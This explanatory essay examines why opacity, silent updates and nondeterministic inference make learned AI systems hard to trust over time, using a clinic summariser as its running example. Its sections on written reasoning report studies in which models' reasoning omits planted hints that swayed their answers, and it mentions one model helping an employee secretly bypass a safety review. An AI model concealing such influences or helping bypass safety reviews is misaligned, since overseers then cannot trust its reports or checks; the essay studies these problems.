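# Why opacity, software updates and behavioural drift make learned AI systems hard to trust over time

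## What it takes to rely on a system that learns and changes

A learned AI system is a computer program that gets its behaviour mainly from training on data, rather than from written instructions as a conventional program does. The best-known examples are large language models, which produce text, and AI agents, which use such models to carry out tasks with other software. Others read medical scans or drive cars. People decide how far to rely on these systems much as they do with any tool, by watching it work for a while and expecting more of the same. Four features of learned systems weaken that expectation. Nobody can reliably predict what a model will do next by examining its internals (opacity). The same request can produce different answers (run-to-run variation). Providers change their systems after release, sometimes without announcing it. A system's responses to similar requests can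 also shift over time (behavioural drift), sometimes even when nobody has changed the model.

Unreliability is a common complaint among people who already use AI. Over one week in December 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to talk to an AI interviewer, and 80,508 people from 159 countries did so, in 70 languages. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026) reports that 26.7% of them raised unreliability, ahead of jobs and the economy (22.3%) and the loss of human autonomy (21.9%). Claude both collected and sorted the answers, and one interview could count under several headings. Respondents voiced 2.3 concerns on average, and for many of them unreliability was not the main one. Worry about jobs was a better predictor of a person's overall view of AI. The respondents were active users who volunteered, so the sample largely misses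 people who gave up on AI because it was unreliable. The category also includes invented facts, fake citations and the work of checking answers, and it does not separate tools that are often wrong from tools that have become less reliable. Still, the complaint comes largely from experience. Of the 37% of respondents who described unreliability as an obstacle to good decisions, 79% had encountered it themselves.

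### One clinic's inference

Suppose a clinic wants to use an AI summariser that turns a doctor's long notes into a paragraph for the next doctor. Staff compare its summaries of 300 old notes with the originals and find no serious errors. By the usual statistical estimate, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about one in a hundred. Next month the clinic will use the summariser on new notes, and nobody will have time to check the results. Can the clinic rely on it?

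In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) ran a check of this kind. They looked for inaccuracies and hallucinations (invented content) in GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo summaries of 100 randomly sampled visits to a San Francisco emergency department. By November 2026 OpenAI, which makes both models, was steering its customers to GPT-6.2. The clinic can't easily borrow a figure from another study either. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summarisation, cites a review of 30 such studies in which only two tested the model on independent data from outside the institutions or populations that had supplied the development data. Hallucination rates in that review ranged from 1.47% to 61.6%. Because the rates vary so widely, the clinic's own 300 notes are the best evidence it has.

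Spelled out, its reasoning goes like this:

1. The summariser did well on the 300 notes.
2. Next month's summariser is the same system.
3. Next month's notes and working conditions resemble those of the test.
4. The summariser's results vary little from one run to the next.
5. So it will do well next month.

Updates cast doubt on the claim that the system is the same. The vendor, or the company whose model the vendor rents, may have changed the underlying system while keeping the name on the screen. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, call a change silent when it materially affects what users see and no public disclosure ties it to a named version and date. After such a change, the 300 notes are evidence about a system the clinic no longer has. They may still be a fair guide, since a new version often resembles the old one, but the old test cannot show how closely the two match.

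Behaviour can drift even when the model is unchanged, which casts doubt on the claim that conditions are alike. An assistant that stores notes from earlier sessions may handle a request differently after a month of notes. The clinic may also adopt a new template or hire a doctor with her own abbreviations. Requests that look alike to the staff may then differ in ways that affect the output.

One pass over 300 notes can't show that results vary little from run to run, because it produces only one summary of each note. If the summariser omits an allergy from a particular note's summary one time in five, a single pass will probably miss the fault, and the clinic will count that note as a success. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that average accuracy cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that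 fails at random just as often. A clinic can work around predictable failures, for example by having a person summarise transplant patients' notes, but it can't do this when the failures might affect any patient.

These problems need separate remedies. Many services have let developers reduce the randomness in a model's output, but Abraham and Bucknall note that this setting works only within one fixed version and does not keep that version available.

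A second way to form expectations about a tool is to examine how it works, which requires no track record for the case at hand. If the clinic calculates doses with a spreadsheet, someone can read the formula and work out what dose it will give for a patient unlike any before. When the formula changes, they can read the change. A learned model is too opaque to check this way, so the clinic must rely entirely on the track record, which updates, drift and variation undermine.

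### Trust, reliance and calibration

Much of the established vocabulary for the clinic's problem comes from research on autopilots, ship navigation and factory control. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) treat trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person towards a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour, and it can occur without trust or be absent despite it. A nurse may trust the summariser but still read the full notes because the software is slow to open, or distrust it but use it anyway because the waiting room is full. The automation's trustworthiness is what it can actually do. Trust is calibrated when it matches that capability, so that people rely on the system as far as it is dependable for the task, and no further.

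Overtrust leads to misuse and distrust to disuse, and Lee and See give examples of both. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The second case is relevant to the clinic because the crew kept trusting a system after it had stopped deserving their trust. Lee and See use the term temporal specificity for how closely a person's trust tracks changes in a system's capability. If a clinic tests a system only once, its trust has very low temporal specificity, however well calibrated it was on the day of the test. To keep its trust up to date, the clinic would need either to be told of changes or to test again.

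The same review sorts the grounds of trust into performance (what the automation does and has done), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers made it for). Trust can be robust when it rests on several of these, but tends to be volatile when it rests on only one. This finding comes from research on trust between people, so applying it to machines is partly conjecture, but it fits the clinic well enough. The staff can judge the tool by its performance and have some idea of its purpose from the vendor's brochure, but they know almost nothing about its process. One alarming summary could lead staff who use the tool without checks to stop using it altogether.

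In *Trust but Verify*, Roff and Danks (2018) separate trust that depends only on judging something predictable or reliable, which suits any artefact, from the deeper trust people place in one another because they understand each other's values, beliefs and dispositions. They call these thin and thick trust in the slides of a talk on the same subject, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*. Soldiers need only thin trust in a rifle, because they only have to know what it will do. They need thick trust in fellow soldiers, because in situations that no training covered it helps to know why a comrade acts as he does. Both kinds of trust are difficult with an autonomous weapon. It adapts to new contexts, so its behaviour is hard to predict, and it may have nothing like human beliefs or reasons for a soldier to understand. The summariser is a much simpler device, and thin trust in it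 would be enough for the clinic. But thin trust requires predictability, which a learned system can lack without being autonomous in any strong sense.

### What stands behind a product name

Whether next month's summariser is "the same system" depends on what the system includes. Its core is a learned model, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. In training, developers run examples through the function, measure how far its output is from the desired one, adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeat this a vast number of times. A trained language model takes in text and gives probabilities for what comes next. Other software picks a continuation, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The weights, which nobody writes by hand, need not change in use; a clinic that sends its notes to a fixed version of a model does not train it by doing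 so.

The clinic uses a whole deployed system, not just the model's weights. Abraham and Bucknall divide such a system into three layers. The model layer holds the weights, which a provider can retrain or compress to run more cheaply. The system layer around it includes the system prompt (standing instructions that the provider adds to every request), safety classifiers that screen requests or answers, the routing that sends a request to one model or another, search and other tools, and the amount of computation the model may use before it answers. The surface layer is the product people use to reach the model, such as a chatbot or the programming interface (API) through which a vendor's software sends its requests. The same model can behave differently in a chatbot than through an API.

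A system's answers can depend on more than the model's weights. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records the November release of healthcare configurations, which pair existing models with a harness (the software that runs the model and its tools) designed for clinical questions. The model's web searches use a dedicated index of medical sources. Revising that index could change the answers a doctor gets without changing the weights.

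A model's name does not always show whether the model behind it can change. A snapshot is one fixed version of a model with its own identifier. An alias is a stable name that the provider can point at different snapshots over time. On Anthropic's API, claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 is a snapshot, and claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that version. But a name without a date is not always an alias. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that from the 4.6 generation onwards, a dateless name such as claude-sonnet-4-6 is a fixed snapshot, and any updated version gets a new name.

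Some aliases move often. OpenAI's chat-latest, which follows the model in ChatGPT, moved in June, August, October and November 2026. OpenAI offers it for testing improvements and recommends other models for products in regular use. Abraham and Bucknall found that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had kept the name deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in nineteen months. It can be hard to find out later which model an alias pointed to on a given day. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a user asked when gpt-4o had begun to point to its August 2024 snapshot and received a home-made list of which alias pointed where.

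The obvious precaution is pinning, which means requesting a particular snapshot of the model. Anthropic's *Models overview* recommended this for products in use, because its aliases typically switched to a new snapshot within a week of its release. Anthropic guarantees that the weights behind an identifier stay fixed, but warns that the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (which picks each next piece of text) can change, occasionally causing minor differences in behaviour. A clinic would want to know whether these "minor" differences could include omitting a patient's allergy.

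Ordinary software also changes, and much of it is hard to see into. *Establishing trust in automated reasoning* (2023) puts most scientific software towards the opaque end of the scale, since users get results whose correctness is not obvious. But such software usually has a recorded version, and users choose when to install the next one. A hospital laboratory can keep release 3.2 of an analysis package for two years, try 3.3 alongside it and compare the two. Web applications and automatic updates have made this practice less common, so the contrast with learned systems is one of degree. Many programmers also follow semantic versioning, a convention in which the first number of a release goes up when a change will break existing uses.

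OpenAI follows that convention for the code libraries it supplies. However, its *Backward compatibility* classifies changes in how a model responds to prompts from one snapshot to the next as non-breaking, on the grounds that model outputs naturally vary and customers should expect this. This is reasonable from a programmer's point of view, because the request still goes through and text still comes back in the agreed format, but the clinic depends on what the text says.

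### How much a track record can carry

Even if the clinic could freeze every layer, it might wonder whether good results alone justify relying on a system whose workings it cannot see. Philosophers of science disagree about this. *Beyond transparency* (2025) defines one account, in which justification for believing an algorithm's output depends on having been shown, directly or indirectly, the path that led to it and having reason to think the path is as shown. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, argue that computer simulations can be trusted without this if they are reliable processes. They base judgments of reliability on four sources: verification and validation, analysis of how robust the results are, a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, and expert knowledge.

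Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, is less comfortable about deep learning, the technique behind today's language models. He accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on such models, but denies that a good test record is enough, for two reasons. First, training can produce several models that score equally well on the test data but behave very differently in use, and the scores do not show which kind one has. Second, in many fields odd cases are individually rare but common as a group, so even a large test set will miss many of them. For the clinic, this means that 300 ordinary notes support a judgment about ordinary notes, but give little evidence of how the system will handle a patient with two transplants and a misfiled history, where a bad summary could do the most harm.

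Both positions hold that a run of successes alone does not justify relying on a system. They differ over how much other support is available, and the clinic has less than a scientist with her own simulation. She can inspect the code, vary the assumptions and ask the people who wrote the equations, while the clinic rents access to a model and sees only its outputs. The clinic's past successes also support relying on a procedure only while that procedure stays the same. Duede accepts that opacity does not matter where people can verify each output independently. The clinic could do this by reading every note in full and comparing it with the summary, but it wanted the summariser to save it that work.

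## Why users cannot predict a learned model by looking inside it

A clinic has to test its summariser on 300 notes because it cannot read the model the way it reads a spreadsheet formula. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) uses Burrell's (2016) division of opacity into three sources, which are secrecy, a lack of technical training, and the nature and scale of machine learning itself. These are separate obstacles, and removing one leaves the others in place. A contract or a law could require a vendor to disclose its model and system prompt, and a clinic without programmers could hire one. Neither step would remove the third obstacle, because machine learning finds patterns across thousands of dimensions at once, in a form that does not match the steps people reason in. Google publishes the weights of its Gemma models, but researchers who have every number still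 cannot say in general what the models will do.

Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know every element of it that bears on whether to accept its result. The process is essentially opaque to her if, given her nature, she could not know all those elements. A vendor's system prompt is opaque to the clinic now but may not be next year, and it is not opaque to the vendor. The model's computation is essentially opaque to everyone. Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, whose steps are too fast and complex for any group of people to follow. But people who build simulations often start from equations they chose, whereas the developers of a language model choose its architecture and data and leave training to set the weights. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving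 target in AI-assisted decision-making*, therefore separates training opacity (experts cannot say how the data produced these weights) from inference opacity (they cannot say why this input produces that output). Even changing the order of the training data can produce a substantially different model.

### Reading a rule and reading a network

Suppose the clinic also has a short program that decides which notes a pharmacist should see:

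- Start the score at 0.
- If the patient is 75 or older, add 1.
- If she takes more than five medicines, add 1.
- If her kidney function reading is below 60, add 2.
- If she takes the blood thinner warfarin, add 2.
- If the score is 3 or more, send the note to the pharmacist.

Under the scoring rule, an 80-year-old who takes four medicines, none of them warfarin, and has a kidney reading of 50 scores 3, so her note goes to the pharmacist. Staff can work this out before she arrives. They can also see that the rule ignores pregnancy and object to that omission.

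A neural network consists of simple steps too. A typical unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total on if it is positive: max(0, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b), where the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights and b is the constant, which is set in training. One unit is easy to follow, but inside a language model the incoming numbers come from thousands of other units instead of standing for age or kidney function, and no single weight is the one for allergies. A model with eight billion weights, small by current standards, needs roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight for every word-sized piece of text. A person doing one operation a second without a break would take about 500 years over each piece. After working out the output for one patient's note this way, she would be no better able to predict the output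 for the next patient's.

The weights, the input and the surrounding software together determine what a learned model will do, but people have no quick way to work out that behaviour from the weights. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a similar difficulty: if a computer followed every molecule in a glass of water, it would produce a mountain of tape, and nobody could find the turbulence in it.

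Any substitute for inspection has to give users a shortcut to predicting the model's behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) judge explanations by whether they help someone predict what a model will do when the input changes. In one of their cases, the model Gemma-3-27B said in 26 of 30 tries that the code randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when it returns numbers from 2 to 11. If the parameter names "max" and "min" were misleading the model, renaming them should prevent the error. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the error in 1 of 30 tries.

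### Explanations built after the fact

Instead of looking inside the model, users commonly rely on a second program that explains it, often by imitating it in simpler terms. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that such explanations must be wrong in some cases, because a simple program that always matched the original would make the original unnecessary. If the simple program matches 90% of the time, 10% of its explanations are wrong, and the user cannot tell which ones.

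Even a model that closely matches another model's outputs can mislead users about how the other model works. COMPAS is a proprietary program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused the program of depending on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are both correlated with race in the data, so a model that uses race can imitate a program that does not. A user who assumed that COMPAS worked like the fitted model would expect a change of race alone to change the score, and might well be wrong.

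A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that most influenced an image classifier's result, but maps for different results can look nearly identical. Rudin shows two such maps for one photograph, one offered as evidence that it contains a Siberian husky and the other that it contains a transverse flute. Hatherley cites experiments in which explanation methods gave reassuring pictures for untrained models, and others in which people did worse with the explanation than with the black box alone.

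Durán and Jongsma also distrust these methods, because they only move the problem. The explaining program is itself opaque, so users need a reason to think its heat map or decision tree represents what happens inside the original. This objection is fair but not decisive, because users could come to trust an explaining program if its predictions proved correct. Someone could make a change to the original and check whether it has the predicted effect, though few explanations come with a record of successful predictions.

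### A model's written reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and this record looks much like a readable mechanism. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested how complete the record is in 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights. The 498 multiple-choice questions covered academic subjects from undergraduate level to graduate science. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint planted in the prompt, such as a user's suggestion that a certain option was right, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 runs, and Young checked whether the model's reasoning in those runs acknowledged the hint.

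Young measured how often models' reasoning acknowledged the hints that had influenced their answers. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. Across all the models, the reasoning acknowledged only 53.9% of the influential hints in which a user suggested an answer, and 35.5% of those that appealed to consistency. Young built on an experiment by Chen and colleagues, which found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

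What users see may be even less informative. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' thinking but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression. A simpler explanation is that short answers leave out most of the thinking that came before them. Either way, someone who sees only the answer will usually not learn about the hint. The exact rates are uncertain, as Young reports that three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and on users' suggestions some methods agreed barely more often than chance.

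In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) tested two small models on material closer to ordinary conversation than exam questions with planted hints. They gave the models people's accounts of ethical conflicts and asked whether the writer was in the wrong, sometimes adding a suggestion that the writer was. With the suggestion, agreement with the community's verdicts fell from 76.2% to 72.6% for Gemma-4-E4B and from 72.3% to 62.5% for a small DeepSeek model. The researchers found that only 4 of 500 Gemma responses and 113 of 500 DeepSeek responses explicitly acknowledged the suggestion. Both counts are low, but they include responses that the suggestion did not sway, so they are not comparable with Young's rates.

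Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that a model's written reasoning can still be highly informative to someone watching for dangerous behaviour, even when it does not mirror the internal computation. But it is a poor basis for predicting the model's output if it omits something that influenced that output. Suppose a doctor opens her note with "probably just anxiety", and the remark skews the model's summary, but the reasoning lists only symptoms. A colleague who reads the reasoning will not foresee what happens when another doctor leaves the remark out.

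### Tracing the computation itself

Interpretability researchers examine a model's activations, the numbers its units produce as it processes text. They look for features, which are patterns of activation that correspond to a recognisable concept, and for circuits, which are the routes by which some features affect others and the output.

Im and colleagues used such methods to find where the unacknowledged suggestion took effect. They held a response fixed and compared the model's probabilities for each next word with and without the suggestion in the prompt. Then they trained a small add-on to alter the activations halfway through the network so that the probabilities under one prompt would match those under the other. For the DeepSeek model, the add-on closed 47.8% of the gap. Much of the effect passed through the words of the question and through punctuation, line breaks and indentation,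 where a human reader would be unlikely to look for a reason. Copying activations at such positions from one run of the original model into another also shifted the model's choice of words.

This improves on reading the transcript, since the method located an influence that was mostly missing from the written reasoning. However, the researchers knew what influence to look for because they had put it there, and the add-on explained less than half of the gap in a model with only eight billion weights. A clinic also probably couldn't forecast much from learning that a line break carries part of a suggestion's effect.

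Karvonen and colleagues tested how well Claude Opus 4.8 could predict whether editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. They collected unexpected behaviours from conversations with users and some simulated agent tasks, edited the prompts, and sampled 30 responses to each version to see which edits changed the behaviour. Claude then received a transcript and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. In some trials it could also consult one of three tools that read the model's activations. Activation oracles are models trained to answer questions about activations, natural-language autoencoders describe activations in words, and sparse autoencoders split them into labelled features.

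None of the tools improved on the transcript alone for either Gemma-3-27B or the smaller Qwen3-8B. Replacing Opus with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made no difference. The tools' output nearly always mentioned both the thing the edit changed and the behaviour, but seldom connected them. When an edit did change the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions included the causal link in 0.6% of cases.

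The result has limits. Similar tools have helped investigators uncover behaviours that other researchers had deliberately trained into a model. The test also barred the predictor from altering activations, as Im and colleagues do, because that would come close to running the experiment instead of predicting its outcome. Still, the researchers had filtered out behaviours that shifted with trivial rewording, such as whether a story's heroine was called Sarah or Anna, because they did not expect anyone to predict those. The conclusion was the same without the filters.

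Running the model again on edited prompts did identify the causes, at a cost of one or two dollars for each behaviour investigated. Karvonen and colleagues also trained models on the results to predict whether a given edit would change their own answers, and the improvement carried over to new cases and new kinds of prompt. This may become a useful tool, but a clinic would again have to rely on a track record, trusting the tool because its past predictions had come true.

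### Whether anyone needs to see inside

Defenders of opaque systems find their best examples in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked. Surgeons, by contrast, had a clear and plausible theory of why removing as much tissue as possible should stop breast cancer from returning, so they performed radical mastectomies until clinical trials showed that less drastic surgery worked as well. If a tested result is often more trustworthy than the theory behind it, a hospital that rejects a more accurate program because nobody can explain it may be harming its patients.

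Durán and Jongsma turn this attitude into a theory of justification. They extend computational reliabilism, Durán and Formanek's account of trust in simulations, to medical AI. In their example, staff may believe the chemotherapy doses a program calculates if its results are trustworthy most of the time. Doctors already take responsibility for MRI scans without being able to explain fully how the scanner works. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) add that trust comes in degrees and that more indicators of reliability can be added to their list. For instance, a program that reports the uncertainty of its results would deserve somewhat more trust.

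They do not think a justified belief settles what to do. Two doctors who both put safety first may respond differently when a reliable program finds that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis. One may give antibiotics at once, while the other may wait for symptoms because of the side effects.

Rudin objects that people often accept opaque models that predict no better than interpretable ones. By her account, COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs, predicts rearrest no better than a learned model of three rules about age and past crimes. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of all COMPAS questionnaires will contain an error. COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current charge, which a judge could see at once if she could read the program. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance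 on a fixed dataset. Being able to interpret the results mattered more, because it let the team find and correct faults in the data and false assumptions.

Her argument is strongest when the data are meaningful quantities, such as ages and counts of offences. She believes that image recognition can also become partly interpretable without losing accuracy, but nobody has a short set of rules that can turn six pages of free text into a good paragraph. The clinic can follow her advice for the pharmacist's rule and perhaps for deciding which notes a person should summarise. For the other summaries, it has to either use an opaque program or have a doctor write them.

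Reliability is also harder to establish than the chemotherapy example suggests. Hatherley points out that a program may do better than doctors across a whole population but worse for one hospital's patients or for people with a particular disease, and that there may be no obvious reason to prefer one of these comparisons. Durán and Jongsma accept part of this, noting that IBM's Watson for Oncology was not equally reliable at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and at the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. Still, the reliabilists seem to be right that a doctor may believe a result she cannot explain, as pilots and pharmacists do daily, when there is good evidence of reliability for the task and patients at hand.

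### When the process keeps changing

An update replaces the process the clinic had come to trust, and Durán and Formanek's four indicators do not carry over to the new one equally well. The validation results and the robustness analysis describe the old version. Most of the history of successes also belongs to the old version, because the new one has only a short record. Expert knowledge carries over best, since doctors still know what a good summary looks like, but they learned where the tool goes wrong by using the old version.

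Hatherley uses the term "update opacity" for cases where experts cannot say why the current version of a model gives a different output from the previous version for the same input. In his example, a doctor enters a patient's details and gets a diagnosis. After an update, she enters the same details for a second patient, alike in every relevant respect, and gets a different diagnosis. The update does not guarantee that the newer diagnosis is better. An explanation of how the current model works would not be enough, because she would also need to know what changed between the versions and why.

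*Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) describes how an update can make users' knowledge of a system out of date without their noticing. Over months, users learn when to accept the system's output and which warnings to take seriously. Reliance that was justified before the update may not be justified afterwards, even though nobody at the hospital has done anything differently. A technical record of the change may exist, but a clinician providing acute care will not have time to read it.

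A reliabilist can answer that the clinic trusts the vendor's whole practice of building, testing and releasing summarisers, not just version 7. If twenty updates have gone by without trouble, the clinic has some reason to expect the same of the next. Most people trust a car maker or a bank this way. But the clinic has to know that there were twenty updates and how each one performed on notes like its own, and when updates are silent it can't even count them. The practice also has to stay much the same, while AI companies keep changing how they train their models. The argument therefore supports general confidence in the supplier, but much less confidence in how the system will handle the allergy line in a transplant patient's summary.

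Hatherley considers the objection that this holds machines to a double standard, since human experts also change their minds without telling anyone, and hospitals revise their guidelines. He replies that unexplained changes do harm in those cases too. Shifting advice on protective equipment early in the COVID-19 pandemic left doctors confused and distrustful. A human expert, however, can explain why her advice changed, and she affects far fewer decisions than a program used at a thousand hospitals. A language model will also produce an explanation when asked, but Young's results give little reason to assume that the explanation will mention what changed its answer.

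### Working out what a change will affect

The clinic's pharmacists are overworked, so it decides to raise the threshold in the short rule from 3 to 4. Before changing the program, staff can work out that only patients who score exactly 3 will drop off the list. These patients have exactly one of the one-point items (age or number of medicines) and exactly one of the two-point items (poor kidney function or warfarin). A doctor can look at that group and decide whether the lighter workload is worth the risk.

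Nobody can list all the ways a new set of weights changes a model's behaviour. A developer who retrains a model to write better code can measure whether it does, but cannot tell from the weights what else has changed, such as how the model summarises notes, because both tasks use the same weights.

The effects of changes in plain English are hardly easier to predict. Karvonen and colleagues traced one model's willingness to help an employee secretly bypass a safety review to an instruction in its system prompt to be "direct, honest, and bold". In another case, a model turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline because the user had written "hooked on being accepted". With "love being accepted" instead, the story stayed a comedy. Neither writer had any way to predict the effect from reading the phrase.

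Suppose the summariser's vendor adds one sentence to its system prompt asking for shorter summaries. The new summaries might leave out padding, or they might leave out an allergy that a doctor mentioned once, on the fourth page of the notes. To find out, someone has to run old notes through the new version and compare the results with the earlier summaries. This test will reveal only the changes that those notes trigger.

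## Why the same request can get different answers

Comparing a new version's summaries with the old ones works best if each version produces the same summary from the same note every time, but often it doesn't. Suppose a doctor complains that a summary left out a patient's penicillin allergy. The vendor reruns the same note with the same weights and system prompt, and this time the summary includes the allergy. The software may pick its words partly at random, by design, or the arithmetic inside the model may come out slightly differently when the server is busier.

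### Random choices by design

At each step of an answer, a language model computes a score for every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary, which typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens (Hydari and Iqbal, *The Token Not Taken*, 2026). The software converts the scores into probabilities and then picks a token. It can always take the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, or it can sample, which means drawing at random so that a token with a probability of 30% is picked 30% of the time.

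Chatbots usually sample, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the leading tokens. The software divides every score by the temperature T before converting it. If only two tokens are in contention, with scores a and b, the first has the probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)/T)).

Suppose the summariser has just listed a patient's medicines. The next token could be "Allergic", with a score of 2, which starts a sentence about the patient's penicillin allergy. It could also be "Discharged", with a score of 1, in which case the rest of the summary doesn't mention the allergy.

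| Temperature | "Allergic" | "Discharged" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62% | 38% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 0.7 | 81% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 0.7% |

At a temperature of 0.7, a common choice in research, nearly one summary in five would omit the allergy. As the temperature falls towards zero, the probability of choosing the most likely token approaches 100%, so "temperature zero" means greedy decoding.

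Even a sampled answer can be repeatable. The random numbers come from a generator that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. Hydari and Iqbal point out that the seed, weights, input, decoding settings and numerical environment together fully determine a sampled answer. A customer may be able to choose the seed but cannot control the numerical environment on a provider's servers.

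Many customers can no longer set the temperature either. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of language models taking a graduate economics exam, notes that Microsoft's documentation lists temperature as unsupported for OpenAI's reasoning models. OpenAI's API rejects a request that includes it, but the same request succeeds through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, that model ignores the setting. A developer could therefore ask for temperature zero, receive an answer and wrongly conclude that the randomness is off. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark for grammar and translation, puts an asterisk on its temperature-zero results because some of the models would not accept the setting.

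### Why temperature zero is not enough

Greedy decoding with fixed weights ought to give one answer per prompt. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, tested this. Horace He and his colleagues sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and had it generate 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different completions, and the most common one occurred only 78 times.

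The explanation starts with how computers store numbers. A floating-point number keeps a fixed count of significant digits and rounds off the rest, so the order of an addition can change its result. Thinking Machines Lab gives this example, in which 1e20 means 1 followed by twenty zeros:

- (0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0
- 0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

In the first line, 0.1 is so small next to the huge number that rounding removes it. In the second, the huge numbers cancel before 0.1 is added, so it remains.

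Language models usually run in a coarse number format such as BF16, a 16-bit format in which the next number after 1 is about 1.008. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the two small numbers are added first, their sum is just large enough for the total to round up to 1.008. If 1 is added before 0.0027, each small number is lost to rounding and the total stays at 1. A model adds up long lists of numbers like these for every token.

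Thread timing rarely explains why a language model would add numbers in a different order for two identical requests. Graphics processors (GPUs) split a sum among thousands of threads, and some operations, known as atomic additions, add the parts in whatever order the threads finish. But the computation that produces a model's next token rarely needs these operations. When He's team ran the same matrix multiplication on a GPU 1,000 times, the results agreed to the last bit. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports the same for whole models, provided that the hardware, software, number format and division of work among GPUs stay fixed. The exceptions came from a few routines for handling compressed weights. Still, many people believe that thread timing determines the order. Yuan and colleagues describe the order as a matter of thread scheduling, and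 Thinking Machines Lab quotes their sentence as an example of the mistake.

When a request is repeated, the main thing that changes is which other requests the server processes with it. Servers process many users' requests together in a batch to use their hardware efficiently, and requests join and leave the batch from one token to the next. The small GPU programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, divide the work differently for different batch sizes. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request that needs the sum of four numbers, a, b, c and d, on a chip with two processors. If the request is alone, the kernel splits the sum evenly between the processors and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If three other requests arrive, there is enough work to give each processor whole requests, and the kernel adds the four numbers from left to right. Both methods are correct,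 but rounding can make their results differ.

Other users' traffic can therefore change an answer, although none of their text enters the computation. The clinic might get one summary of a note on Monday morning and a different one late on Sunday night. The server is deterministic from the provider's side, since the same set of requests in the same arrangement would give the same results, but not from the clinic's, because the clinic can neither see nor control the other requests. Thinking Machines Lab adds that the same variation would occur on ordinary processors or Google's TPU chips.

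Batch size is the best-known influence, but Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) list others in *Vosti*. A server may split a long prompt into chunks whose size depends on the load, or reuse stored results from an earlier prompt that began with the same words. Either can change the order in which numbers are added.

### How one token changes the rest

Rounding differences are usually tiny and don't usually change which token is most probable, but they can when two tokens have similar probabilities. In one pair of greedy runs that Yuan and colleagues examined, the model first gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the second run, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the two answers diverged at that word.

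Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured the shifts in token probabilities directly, using four models on NVIDIA and Huawei chips. The shifts were about the same size in every model. They were largest for tokens with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, and much smaller near 0 or 1. An answer is therefore less likely to change when the model gives one token a probability near 1 at each step, though longer answers offer more chances for a different token to be chosen. Fu and colleagues also infer that rounding affects sampled answers, because it alters the probabilities from which the software draws.

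Once two runs of the same request pick different tokens, each continues from the text it has produced, so their inputs now differ. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through a small Llama model one at a time, and then again on a server handling about six new requests a second. The two outputs for a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, but almost nowhere after it.

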